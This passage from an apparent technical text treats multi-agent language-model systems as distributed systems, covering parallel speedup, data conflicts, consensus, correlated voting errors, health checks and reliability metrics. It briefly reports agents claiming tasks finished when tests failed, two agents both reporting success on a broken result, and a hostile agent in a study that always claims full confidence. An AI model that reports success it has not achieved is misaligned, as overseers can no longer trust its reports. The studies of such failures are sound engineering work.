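As the kernel example shows, extra agents help only if the work can be divided. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the upper limit. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, $s$ workers can speed it up by at most

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and five agents, the limit is $1/(0.1 + 0.18)$, or about 3.6. No number of agents could raise it above 10.

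Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents follow this pattern. Each team had one to five agents, all using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). A team had to write 20 small functions for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a drawing program. In the most parallel version, 18 of the functions were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, and in the most serial version, 16 formed such a chain. The researchers ran each combination five times.

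In one experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance, giving each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose their own tasks and coordinated through messages.

| Median result | Preassigned | Self-organising |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest member, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

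The typical self-organising team was therefore slower than one agent working alone. Its members overwrote one another's files, started functions before the ones they depended on were ready, and spent rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function at once. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-organising teams did lose less time to slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unclaimed work.

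Preassigned teams sped up most on the parallel tasks, as Amdahl's law predicts, though they generally stayed below the limit it sets. On the most serial tasks, they used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens for a speedup of 1.13.

These results support part of the analogy with distributed systems. Teams of agents have the conflicts, messaging overhead and delays that the theory predicts. But Amdahl's law is arithmetic about dividing work and applies equally to teams of people, so we learn little about agents in particular from finding that they follow it.

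The experiment also doesn't show that the standard remedies work. Both kinds of team had a lock on each file, but the self-organising agents overwrote one another, probably because they held the lock only while writing, not from the time they read the file. The preassigned teams avoided most conflicts because the program that divided their work had complete information about the dependencies. A planning agent that has to discover the dependencies might do much worse.

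The real gap in speed is probably larger than reported, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that reached a time limit, and all 91 reruns involved self-organising teams. They counted a run as complete when the agents reported that they had finished, whether or not the tests passed. Each function also had its own file, which made the work unusually easy to divide.

### Tracking what each agent reads and writes

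Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, looked at what happens when the plan is missing some of the dependencies. They argue that the software that starts the agents usually tracks which task follows which, but not what data each task uses. They propose recording a footprint for every task, made up of a set $R$ of everything it reads and a set $W$ of everything it writes. Tasks 1 and 2 conflict if

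$$W_1 \cap (R_2 \cup W_2) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad W_2 \cap R_1 \neq \varnothing$$

The software must then put every conflicting pair in order, while other tasks can run in parallel.

In their main example, agents removed an outdated option from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. One agent changed the central component, and three others then updated the code that uses it. Two of those three edited the same test file, and the merge kept only one version of the shared setup. The tests still passed, although some no longer tested what they were meant to. Another agent started after the first had finished, as planned, but its code used a field that the first had deleted, because nobody had recorded that the code needed it.

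Running the tasks in parallel, in the planned order but without tracking data dependencies, took about 40% less time than running them in sequence and produced broken code. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan to a planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan produced correct code and took about 19% less time than the sequential one (1.23 times as fast), so roughly half the apparent gain had come from skipping necessary waits. This speedup doesn't appear to include the time taken by the failed run, which the planning model needed to find the dependencies.

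The evidence is limited because Mraz and colleagues used only four programming tasks, averaged over five runs each, and only the Django task tested a repaired plan. On the easiest task, agents succeeded without coordination and were up to 2.4 times as fast, because the instructions already contained the important dependencies. On the remaining two tasks, the planners produced faulty plans however the agents were scheduled, so better data tracking would not have been enough.

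### Undeclared reads and conflicts of meaning

A serializable database can detect conflicts because every read passes through it, but an agent may learn the same fact from a file, a search, a web page or another agent's message. An agent also reads far more than it uses, and nobody knows in advance what it will read. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that tried to reconstruct agents' reads from their web traffic and missed 74% of the reads on a set of programming tasks.

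Mraz and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent has read everything the harness puts into the model's input. This is safe but produces false alarms. For example, if an agent searches a whole project for one word, any later change to the project counts as a conflict.

Even a complete list of an agent's reads doesn't show which ones affected its decision. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that correcting a shared record doesn't show that an agent received the correction or acted on it.

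Two changes can also be compatible as text but contradict each other in meaning. Mraz and colleagues describe one agent that finds no code using a function and deletes it, while another sees the function and adds code that calls it. The agents edit different files, so the changes merge cleanly, but the program breaks. In the shop, one agent might send a replacement lamp while another refunds the original. The shipping and payment records are each valid, but the customer should have received only the replacement or the refund.

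Databases have this problem too. In write skew, two writes are each valid but conflict in meaning. A serializable database can prevent this without interpreting the data, because it tracks what each transaction read. With agents, those reads are missing, so software with no record that the second agent relied on the function has to detect the contradiction from the meaning of the two changes.

Dividing the data among agents doesn't solve this. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, one agent repaired services that were running a faulty software version. A second agent set up a trial copy of one of those services, using the version it had just read. The agents never wrote to the same item, but the trial copy ended up with the faulty version and both agents reported success.

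Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are really conflicts over shared data. They cite a comparison that is good evidence that isolation matters. A programming team whose agents each had an isolated copy of the code solved 63.3% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for a team sharing one copy and 57.2% for a single agent.

Their estimate of how common such conflicts are is less convincing. They attribute the whole "inter-agent misalignment" group in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent data. But some failures in that group, such as restarting a conversation, can happen when agents take turns and nothing changes in between. Khan argues nearly the opposite, that such taxonomies contain few conflicts over data because agents rarely compete for data in current benchmarks.

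### Repairing a conflict instead of starting again

When a database transaction fails a version check, the database discards it and the program runs it again. Mraz and colleagues think agents could do better by examining the conflict and changing only the affected work. They did not test this, but Lyu and colleagues built and measured a system that does it.

The CoAgent system gives the agents a fixed order at the start. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and what to correct. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep responding to each other's corrections forever. If writes happen in the wrong order, ordinary code reverses them using prepared undo steps, much as in a saga, and then reapplies them.

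In the test with the trial copy, the second agent received the notice and changed one setting:

| Method | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Across all ten pairs, notifying and repairing was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The trials used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so stronger models may make fewer such mistakes. However, Lyu and colleagues wrote the conflicts themselves and used only two agents at a time. A larger team would produce more notices to judge.

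Repair is most promising for programming, where agents can reverse most changes and run tests on the result. Carlini reports that the agents resolved frequent merge conflicts. Lin found that a separate agent for resolving conflicts only slowed the others down. But the tests have to cover whatever the conflict broke. In the Django example, the tests passed even though the merge had discarded part of their setup.

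Repair is a poor fit for the refund budget. A serializable transaction enforces the limit every time, but an agent that misjudges one notice in twenty would sometimes overspend. CoAgent also can't undo payments or emails, so it holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. If one of those agents stalls for an hour, every refund behind it waits. The shop should keep the short transaction at the payment service and let agents repair conflicts in ticket notes and draft emails, where someone can still correct a mistake.

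## Redundancy, voting and consensus

If the payment service that enforces the refund budget runs on one machine, a crash stops refunds, so the shop would normally run several copies of the service. It might also run several copies of the refund agent and let them vote on difficult tickets. Engineers call both arrangements redundancy, but the word covers three aims. Spare copies keep a service available after a crash. A consensus protocol makes the copies agree on one value, such as which of two refunds came first. A vote is meant to find the correct answer, such as whether a customer is owed a refund, and it works well only if the voters make different mistakes.

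### Keeping copies of a service identical

A replicated state machine is the usual way to keep copies of a service in step. Every copy starts in the same state and performs the same operations in the same order, so they all end in the same state. Suppose the payment service runs on three machines and has $60 left in the refund budget:

1. One machine, the leader, receives a request to reserve $40 for the lamp and gives it the next position in its log, 812.
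2. The leader sends entry 812 to the other two machines.
3. Once two of the three machines have stored the entry, counting the leader, the entry is final.
4. Each machine performs the final entries in order and arrives at $20.

If the leader crashes, at least one of the other two machines has entry 812, and only a machine with every committed entry can become the new leader.

The logged operations have to be deterministic. If entry 812 were "decide what to do about this ticket" and each machine used its own copy of a model to decide, one might refund $40 while another issued store credit. The machines would then be in different states despite having identical logs. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why Paxos and Raft, two standard consensus protocols, don't suit groups of agents that reason together.

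As with durable execution, the remedy is to call the model once and record its decision in the log as an ordinary entry. Setting the temperature to 0 is not a safe substitute on a busy server.

### How many copies a service needs

A service that has to survive $f$ failed copies needs $2f+1$ copies in total if a failed copy simply stops, so three copies can survive one crash. If copies can have Byzantine faults, such as sending different messages to different machines, the service generally needs $3f+1$ copies, or four to survive one faulty copy.

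Both numbers come from counting overlaps. With $n$ copies, a protocol can't wait for more than $n-f$ replies, because the other $f$ may never come. Any two groups of $n-f$ copies have at least $n-2f$ members in common. When failed copies only stop, one common member is enough to carry a decision from one group to the next:

$$n - 2f \ge 1$$

When they may lie, up to $f$ of the common members could be lying, and there has to be one more:

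$$n - 2f \ge f + 1$$

These thresholds hold only if no more than $f$ copies fail. Messages must also eventually start arriving within some time limit, or the service may stall. A service can survive Byzantine faults with fewer copies if messages are signed and delays have a known limit.

Neither threshold guarantees that the agreed value is correct. Classical consensus requires only that a working copy proposed it. If the refund agent confuses order 5127 with order 5172, all three machines will record a refund on the wrong order.

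### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three copies of the refund agent each decide whether a ticket qualifies for a refund. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop follows the majority. There are only two possible answers, so copies that are wrong always agree with each other. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

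or 2.8%.

Now suppose that 60% of each copy's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading sentence in the ticket. A simple model is that the copies behave as one on 60% of tickets and independently on the rest:

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.028 \approx 0.071$$

Voting now reduces the error rate only from 10% to 7.1%. Five copies would reduce it to 6.3%, and no number of copies could bring it below 6%.

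The exact figure depends on the statistical model. If the shared cause makes all three copies wrong on 6% of tickets and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 6.5% of tickets. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead assumes a hidden factor that shifts every voter towards or away from the right answer by a varying amount. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.6 in that factor, its formula gives an error rate of about 4.9% even with unlimited voters.

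A common summary is the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated votes are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. In the simple model, $\rho$ is 0.6, so the three copies' votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

### Separately written programs with the same faults

Correlated errors predate AI. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority of their outputs. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar data showed a missile threat. After each program passed 200 tests, the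 researchers ran each one on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. The shared faults appeared in programs by students at both universities. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers.

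Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of about 700 failures per million tests for a single program and 40 for voting groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million tests. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the assumption that failures are independent.

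*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

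Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average, though Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence for the method. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

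### Shared errors among language models

Recent measurements cover several kinds of tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check online shops' product descriptions, and Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested models that answer questions about images. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used multiple-choice legal questions. The newest, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

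| Study | Voters | Worth in independent votes | Majority vote against the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 developers | 2.2 | 72.0% against 71.8% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 2.6 | Vote better |
| Bugaud | 17 models, 8 families | 2.5–3.6 | Not compared here |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | Not calculated | 84.3% against 90.5% |
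| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different models | 1.65 | Not compared here |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the majority vote.

Using different models is better than asking one model repeatedly. In the November study, errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At 0.91, thirty answers are worth only about 1.1 independent votes. Changing the instructions is a weak substitute for changing the model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each attempt at a mathematics problem a different strategy, but this did not fix the repeated mistakes.

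It is less clear whether the models need to come from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a worthwhile difference. Kohli found a gap of only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two developers. The November study found no distinguishable difference. Developers train on much of the same text, which may explain why mixing developers often helps little.

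These studies mostly used small or older models, and some of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people. Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Testing the Six Sigma Agent's claims

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims that voting can make unreliable models extremely reliable. Its name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents. Software groups similar answers and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise, it adds agents, up to 13. When each agent is wrong 5% of the time, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 defects per million, 14,700 times fewer than with one agent.

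It is a mistake to treat model errors as crash faults, because a crashed agent gives no answer, while an agent that misreads an invoice gives a plausible wrong one. A group of $2f+1$ agents can still tolerate $f$ errors if trusted software counts the votes, because $f+1$ correct answers outvote $f$ wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. But one confusing invoice can mislead every agent, so more than $f$ answers may be wrong.

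Patel and colleagues provide a formula for correlated errors, the same mixture as in the refund example:

$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\, p$$

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different models. With $p = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million. That is about one-twelfth of a single agent's defect rate, but still more than 1,000 times the headline figure. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the formula gives nearly 20,000 defects per million.

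The paper nevertheless states that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This figure comes from an algebra error. Solving the formula correctly for 13 agents and 3.4 defects per million gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

The claim has a problem even if the errors are independent. In about 30 cases per million, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong. If their wrong answers matched, as the paper's bound assumes, the system would accept them without adding any agents. According to the appendix, the defect figures are calculated from the probability formula, so they are predictions rather than counts of observed mistakes.

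The system makes good use of disagreement. In one case, five agents split three to two on how serious a security report was, and the split prompted a human review.

### When to stop deliberating

Agents can also read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before they vote, which makes it harder to decide when to stop. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, one agent switches from 17 to 13, giving the correct answer a majority. Stopping at the first majority would have produced the wrong answer, 17.

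The Aegean protocol accepts an answer when enough agents agree on it and the agreement lasts for a set number of rounds. By default, two of three agents must agree for two rounds. On school mathematics problems, requiring two rounds of agreement instead of one raised accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy.

Aegean also stops waiting for slow agents once enough others agree. On one set of competition problems, the fastest model averaged 5.8 seconds a round and the slowest averaged 371. Compared with a system that waited for every agent, Aegean cut average delays by a factor of 1.2 to 20, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

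Deliberation itself helped with hard Olympiad mathematics problems, where the best single model scored 18%, Aegean 47% and the slower system 49.5%. This is probably because agents can check each other's steps in written solutions. On simple right-or-wrong judgements, however, *SLMJury* (2026) found that debate among small models never beat the strongest model in the group.

Aegean's guarantees depend on two assumptions. Failed agents must stop responding rather than give bad answers, and an agent that reads several solutions must never produce one worse than the best of them. Ruan and colleagues support the second assumption with average scores, such as a weak model's rise from 3% to 54% on competition problems after it saw a stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model didn't get worse overall. But the proof needs the second assumption to hold on every problem, and it wouldn't hold if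 a persuasive wrong argument led an agent to reject a better solution.

### Groups with a faulty or hostile member

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, but for an agreement to be valid, the chosen number had to be one that an honest agent had started with. Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

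Adding hostile agents made agreement even rarer, mostly because the group ran out of time. The group seldom settled on an invalid number. With the larger of the two models, merely warning agents that hostile members might be present lowered the rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% in groups that had none.

Both models were small, so stronger ones may do better. But an ordinary program can solve the version without hostile agents by taking the first agent's number. When a group only needs to agree on a value, the harness should use a standard protocol rather than leave the models to negotiate.

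In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents looking for a correct answer. Unlike Patel and colleagues, they count an agent that makes an honest mistake as Byzantine, because the other agents can't tell it from a hostile one. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always claimed complete confidence.

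In an earlier method, agents favoured answers that other agents gave with high reported confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as the agents exchanged answers. Lee and colleagues instead had each agent score the answers it received and discard the lowest-scoring ones, and accuracy stayed at 69.5%. This prevents a hostile agent from inflating its own score, but an agent that shares the group's misconception will still give the wrong answer a high score.

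### When a check is worth more than another vote

In the refund example, adding voters could not bring the error rate below 6%. A single agent with a check that catches half of its mistakes would have an error rate of 5%, and the shop would pay for one model call instead of many. The check must also let correct refunds through, or the shop will save money but block legitimate work.

The best checks use information that a mistake shared by the agents can't affect. For example, comparing the order number in the refund with the one on the ticket catches a mix-up even if every copy of the agent makes it. Checking whether a refund took effect before retrying it also helps, because the answer comes from the payment service rather than from the agents.

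A test is a less independent check on a program if its author could have misunderstood the task in the same way as the programmer. Knight and Leveson note that people who write tests may make the same errors as programmers, and cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. If a model writes both a program and its tests, a passing test may add little more evidence than a second vote from that model. A test gives better evidence if its expected result comes from a trusted older program or a worked example.

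Some questions, like whether a photo shows a broken lamp, have no such check. The shop could then ask two different models and send the ticket to Maria if they disagree. Kohli's results support using disagreement as a warning, since the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of those where they didn't. But the models disagreed on 68% of the items, so a large panel could send Maria most of the tickets. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent, so the shop shouldn't authorise a large refund on agreement alone. Once the shop has decided, the harness should send a single refund, because three agents each acting on the result could pay the customer $120 for a $40 lamp.

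## Health checks, reliability targets and staged rollouts

Extra copies of the refund agent help only if the shop can detect when one stops working. Operators of ordinary services do this with automatic health checks. They also set numerical reliability targets and release changes gradually, so that a bad change reaches few customers. These practices work well for an agent that has crashed, slowed down or run out of money. But an agent that responds promptly and refunds the wrong orders passes most of the checks, so the shop also has to measure how often the agent's work is correct.

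### Liveness and readiness checks

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on many machines, regularly tests each program by running code beside it or sending it a network request. It can then restart an unhealthy program or stop sending traffic to one that isn't ready (Kubernetes, *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*).

A liveness check determines when to restart a program. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a deadlock, where a program is running but can't make progress. A readiness check determines whether to send the program new work. If the refund agent's model provider is down, the harness should fail the readiness check so new tickets wait. It should still pass the liveness check, because restarting the harness can't repair the provider and would interrupt tickets in progress.

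The harness answers both checks, so they will pass even while the model looks up order 5127 for the fortieth time. To check progress as well, the shop can set an alert for any ticket still open after two minutes, since a run normally takes nine seconds. It can also send a test ticket with a known answer through a sandbox every few minutes. This would reveal a missing tool or a broken prompt, but not a mistake that affects one ticket in 50.

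### Circuit breakers and loops

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. For example, if the payment service times out five times in a row, the harness "opens" the breaker and sends no more requests for 30 seconds. It then allows one test request and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. With an agent, the test should be a harmless lookup rather than a refund. Until normal traffic resumes, the harness should pause runs that need the service, as it would during a gateway failure.

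An ordinary circuit breaker counts errors, so it doesn't open when the payment service successfully processes bad refunds. The shop could add a second breaker that stops all refunds when the hourly total reaches three times its usual level.

Loops need a different check. As *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains, an agent without an effective limit can keep repeating model calls and tool calls indefinitely. Popular agent frameworks therefore offer a cap on the number of rounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 as typical, and recommends separate limits on time and money. (A proxy can enforce the token budget.)

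A cap on rounds stops a loop only after the agent has wasted all of them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a faster method, which compares each call's tool name and arguments with earlier ones and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a loop only if the same call also returns the same result. In one of its examples, an agent searching for unvisited servers kept finding the same server because it never marked that server as visited.

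Comparing results avoids a false alarm when an agent checks a delivery several times and gets a new location each time. It still raises a false alarm when an agent keeps checking a payment that stays "pending" for a minute, and it misses an agent that rewords a useless search every round. The harness could allow repeated status checks at growing intervals, and separately stop any run in which the agent has gone ten rounds without changing the ticket or learning anything new.

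### Service level objectives and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) might require the refund agent to finish 99.9% of tickets without a technical failure. The error budget is the remainder:

$$\text{error budget} = 1 - \text{SLO}$$

At 10,000 tickets a day, the shop handles about 300,000 a month, so its monthly error budget is 300 technical failures. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains that a team may keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. Once the budget is used up, the team makes only urgent fixes until some of it is restored or a new month begins.

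This works unchanged for outages and delays but is harder to apply to wrong decisions. If the shop sets a target of 98% correct decisions, it accepts 6,000 wrong ones a month, and it may not learn of many of them until weeks later. Freezing releases does little to reduce errors caused by a new kind of ticket. When the agent exceeds its budget for wrong decisions, the shop should reduce what the agent may do alone, for example by sending every refund above $20 to Maria's team.

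Errors also differ in severity, but a refund that is $2 too high and an email that reveals another customer's address would each use one unit of the error budget. The shop should set a separate limit for serious errors, and a single disclosure of private data may be reason enough to stop the agent.

### A hundred steps at 99%

A high success rate per step can still produce a low success rate per task. If an agent takes 100 steps, and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

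$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or 37%. People often use this calculation to argue that agents can't do long tasks. It assumes that one failed step ruins the task and that failures are independent, and both assumptions are often false.

In the multi-agent runs that *MASIF* (2026) examined, agents corrected 20.3% of intermediate errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step recovered from the same share of its errors, its rate of unrepaired errors would fall to about 0.65% per step, and 52% of its 100-step runs would succeed.

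Failures also cluster. Suppose 90% of tickets are easy and the agent never fails a step on them, while on the other 10% each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but about 90% of runs now succeed, because the failures are confined to the hard tickets. Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. If each step gets harder as the model's input grows longer, a success rate measured on short tasks will overstate the rate on long ones.

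*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on individual tasks that involve calling APIs, and on chains of up to 20 such tasks. Multiplying the success rates for individual tasks predicted that the models would complete 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, not counting two chains that none of them could complete.

Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so an agent could make a harmless mistake at step 3 and still pass. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that can handle the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones. They didn't measure how much each explanation contributes. Success still fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on the chains, so longer tasks are harder, but multiplying success rates for individual tasks exaggerates the decline.

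### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who repeat a task report two quite different numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimates from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

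If the refund agent handles a test ticket correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, its estimated chance over two attempts ($k=2$) is 96% for succeeding at least once and 54% for succeeding both times. These estimates require each attempt to start from the same state, so the shop has to reset its test database between attempts.

Pass@k is useful for a programming agent if someone can test several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that acts on its first answer, such as the refund agent, whose first attempt sends the money even if it is wrong.

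Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency and robustness separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, its consistency is

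$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

This score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. The robustness tests involved rewording the instructions, changing the format of the tools' data, and making tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose greatly, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled failing tools well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more problems, though the effect varied widely between models. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, but the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

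The claim of slow progress depends partly on the scoring. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, which raises the scores of weak models. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same researchers publish their scores, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.69 for overall reliability and one with 80.0% scores 0.85. The researchers' first published consistency formula also gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and they later corrected it.

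Benchmarks with repeated attempts avoid this problem because they give an agent no credit for failing consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used financial audits. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) instead gave the agent ten versions of each kind of office task, with different records and values, which is closer to the shop's situation.

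| Study | Model | Attempts | Average success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Best of 11 models | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 versions | 78.7% | 40.6% |

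If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on each of the 507 tasks, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The shop can therefore find the kinds of ticket the agent always handles correctly and send the others to staff. It should identify the reliable kinds by repeated testing, because Rabanser and colleagues found that models' stated confidence is still an uneven guide to which tasks they will get wrong.

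The best model can depend on whether it needs to succeed at least once or on every attempt. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 programming tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one test in *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times.

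The gap between single-attempt and repeated success isn't always large. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the leading models' success rate was only 2 to 4 points lower when they had to succeed in all five attempts than when they had to succeed in one. Many of those tasks were short and easy for current models, though, and every obstacle came with a truthful hint.

### Canary releases

According to Roth (2015), of Google, most outages of Google's services came from deploying a change. A canary release limits the damage by sending a small share of the traffic to the new version, the canary, while the old version, the control, handles the rest. If the canary does worse than the control, the operator switches its traffic back.

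A new model, or an edit to the standing instructions, a tool description or the refund policy, can change which refunds the agent issues even when the harness code stays the same. The shop should give each combination of these and the harness code a version number, request a fixed model version if the provider offers one, and release edited instructions as carefully as new code.

It can be hard to tell whether a provider has changed a model or its results are just varying as usual. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs. In a later run, its result dropped by more than it had varied across those three, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the model had changed.

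A canary needs enough tickets to reveal a difference. Suppose the old version mishandles $p_1 = 2\%$ of tickets and the new one $p_2 = 4\%$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

tickets. If the canary gets 5% of the shop's traffic, or 500 tickets a day, this takes a little over two days and produces about 23 extra failures. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 tickets per group, or 47 days. A canary is therefore a poor way to discover rare, serious errors, and the shop should roll back at the first refund to an unknown card without waiting for the statistics.

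The formula assumes that each ticket is different and that the results are compared only once, at the end. Running 114 tickets ten times each gives less information than running 1,140 different tickets once, because the same ticket tends to fail for the same reason. Checking the results every morning and stopping at the first apparent difference also raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, unless the statistical test allows for repeated checks.

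### Judging whether a run succeeded

All these measurements depend on a person or program deciding which runs failed. Many of the failed runs in Li and colleagues' tests ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the data. Their benchmark therefore checks the database afterwards and fails a run if the agent missed a required change or made an extra one.

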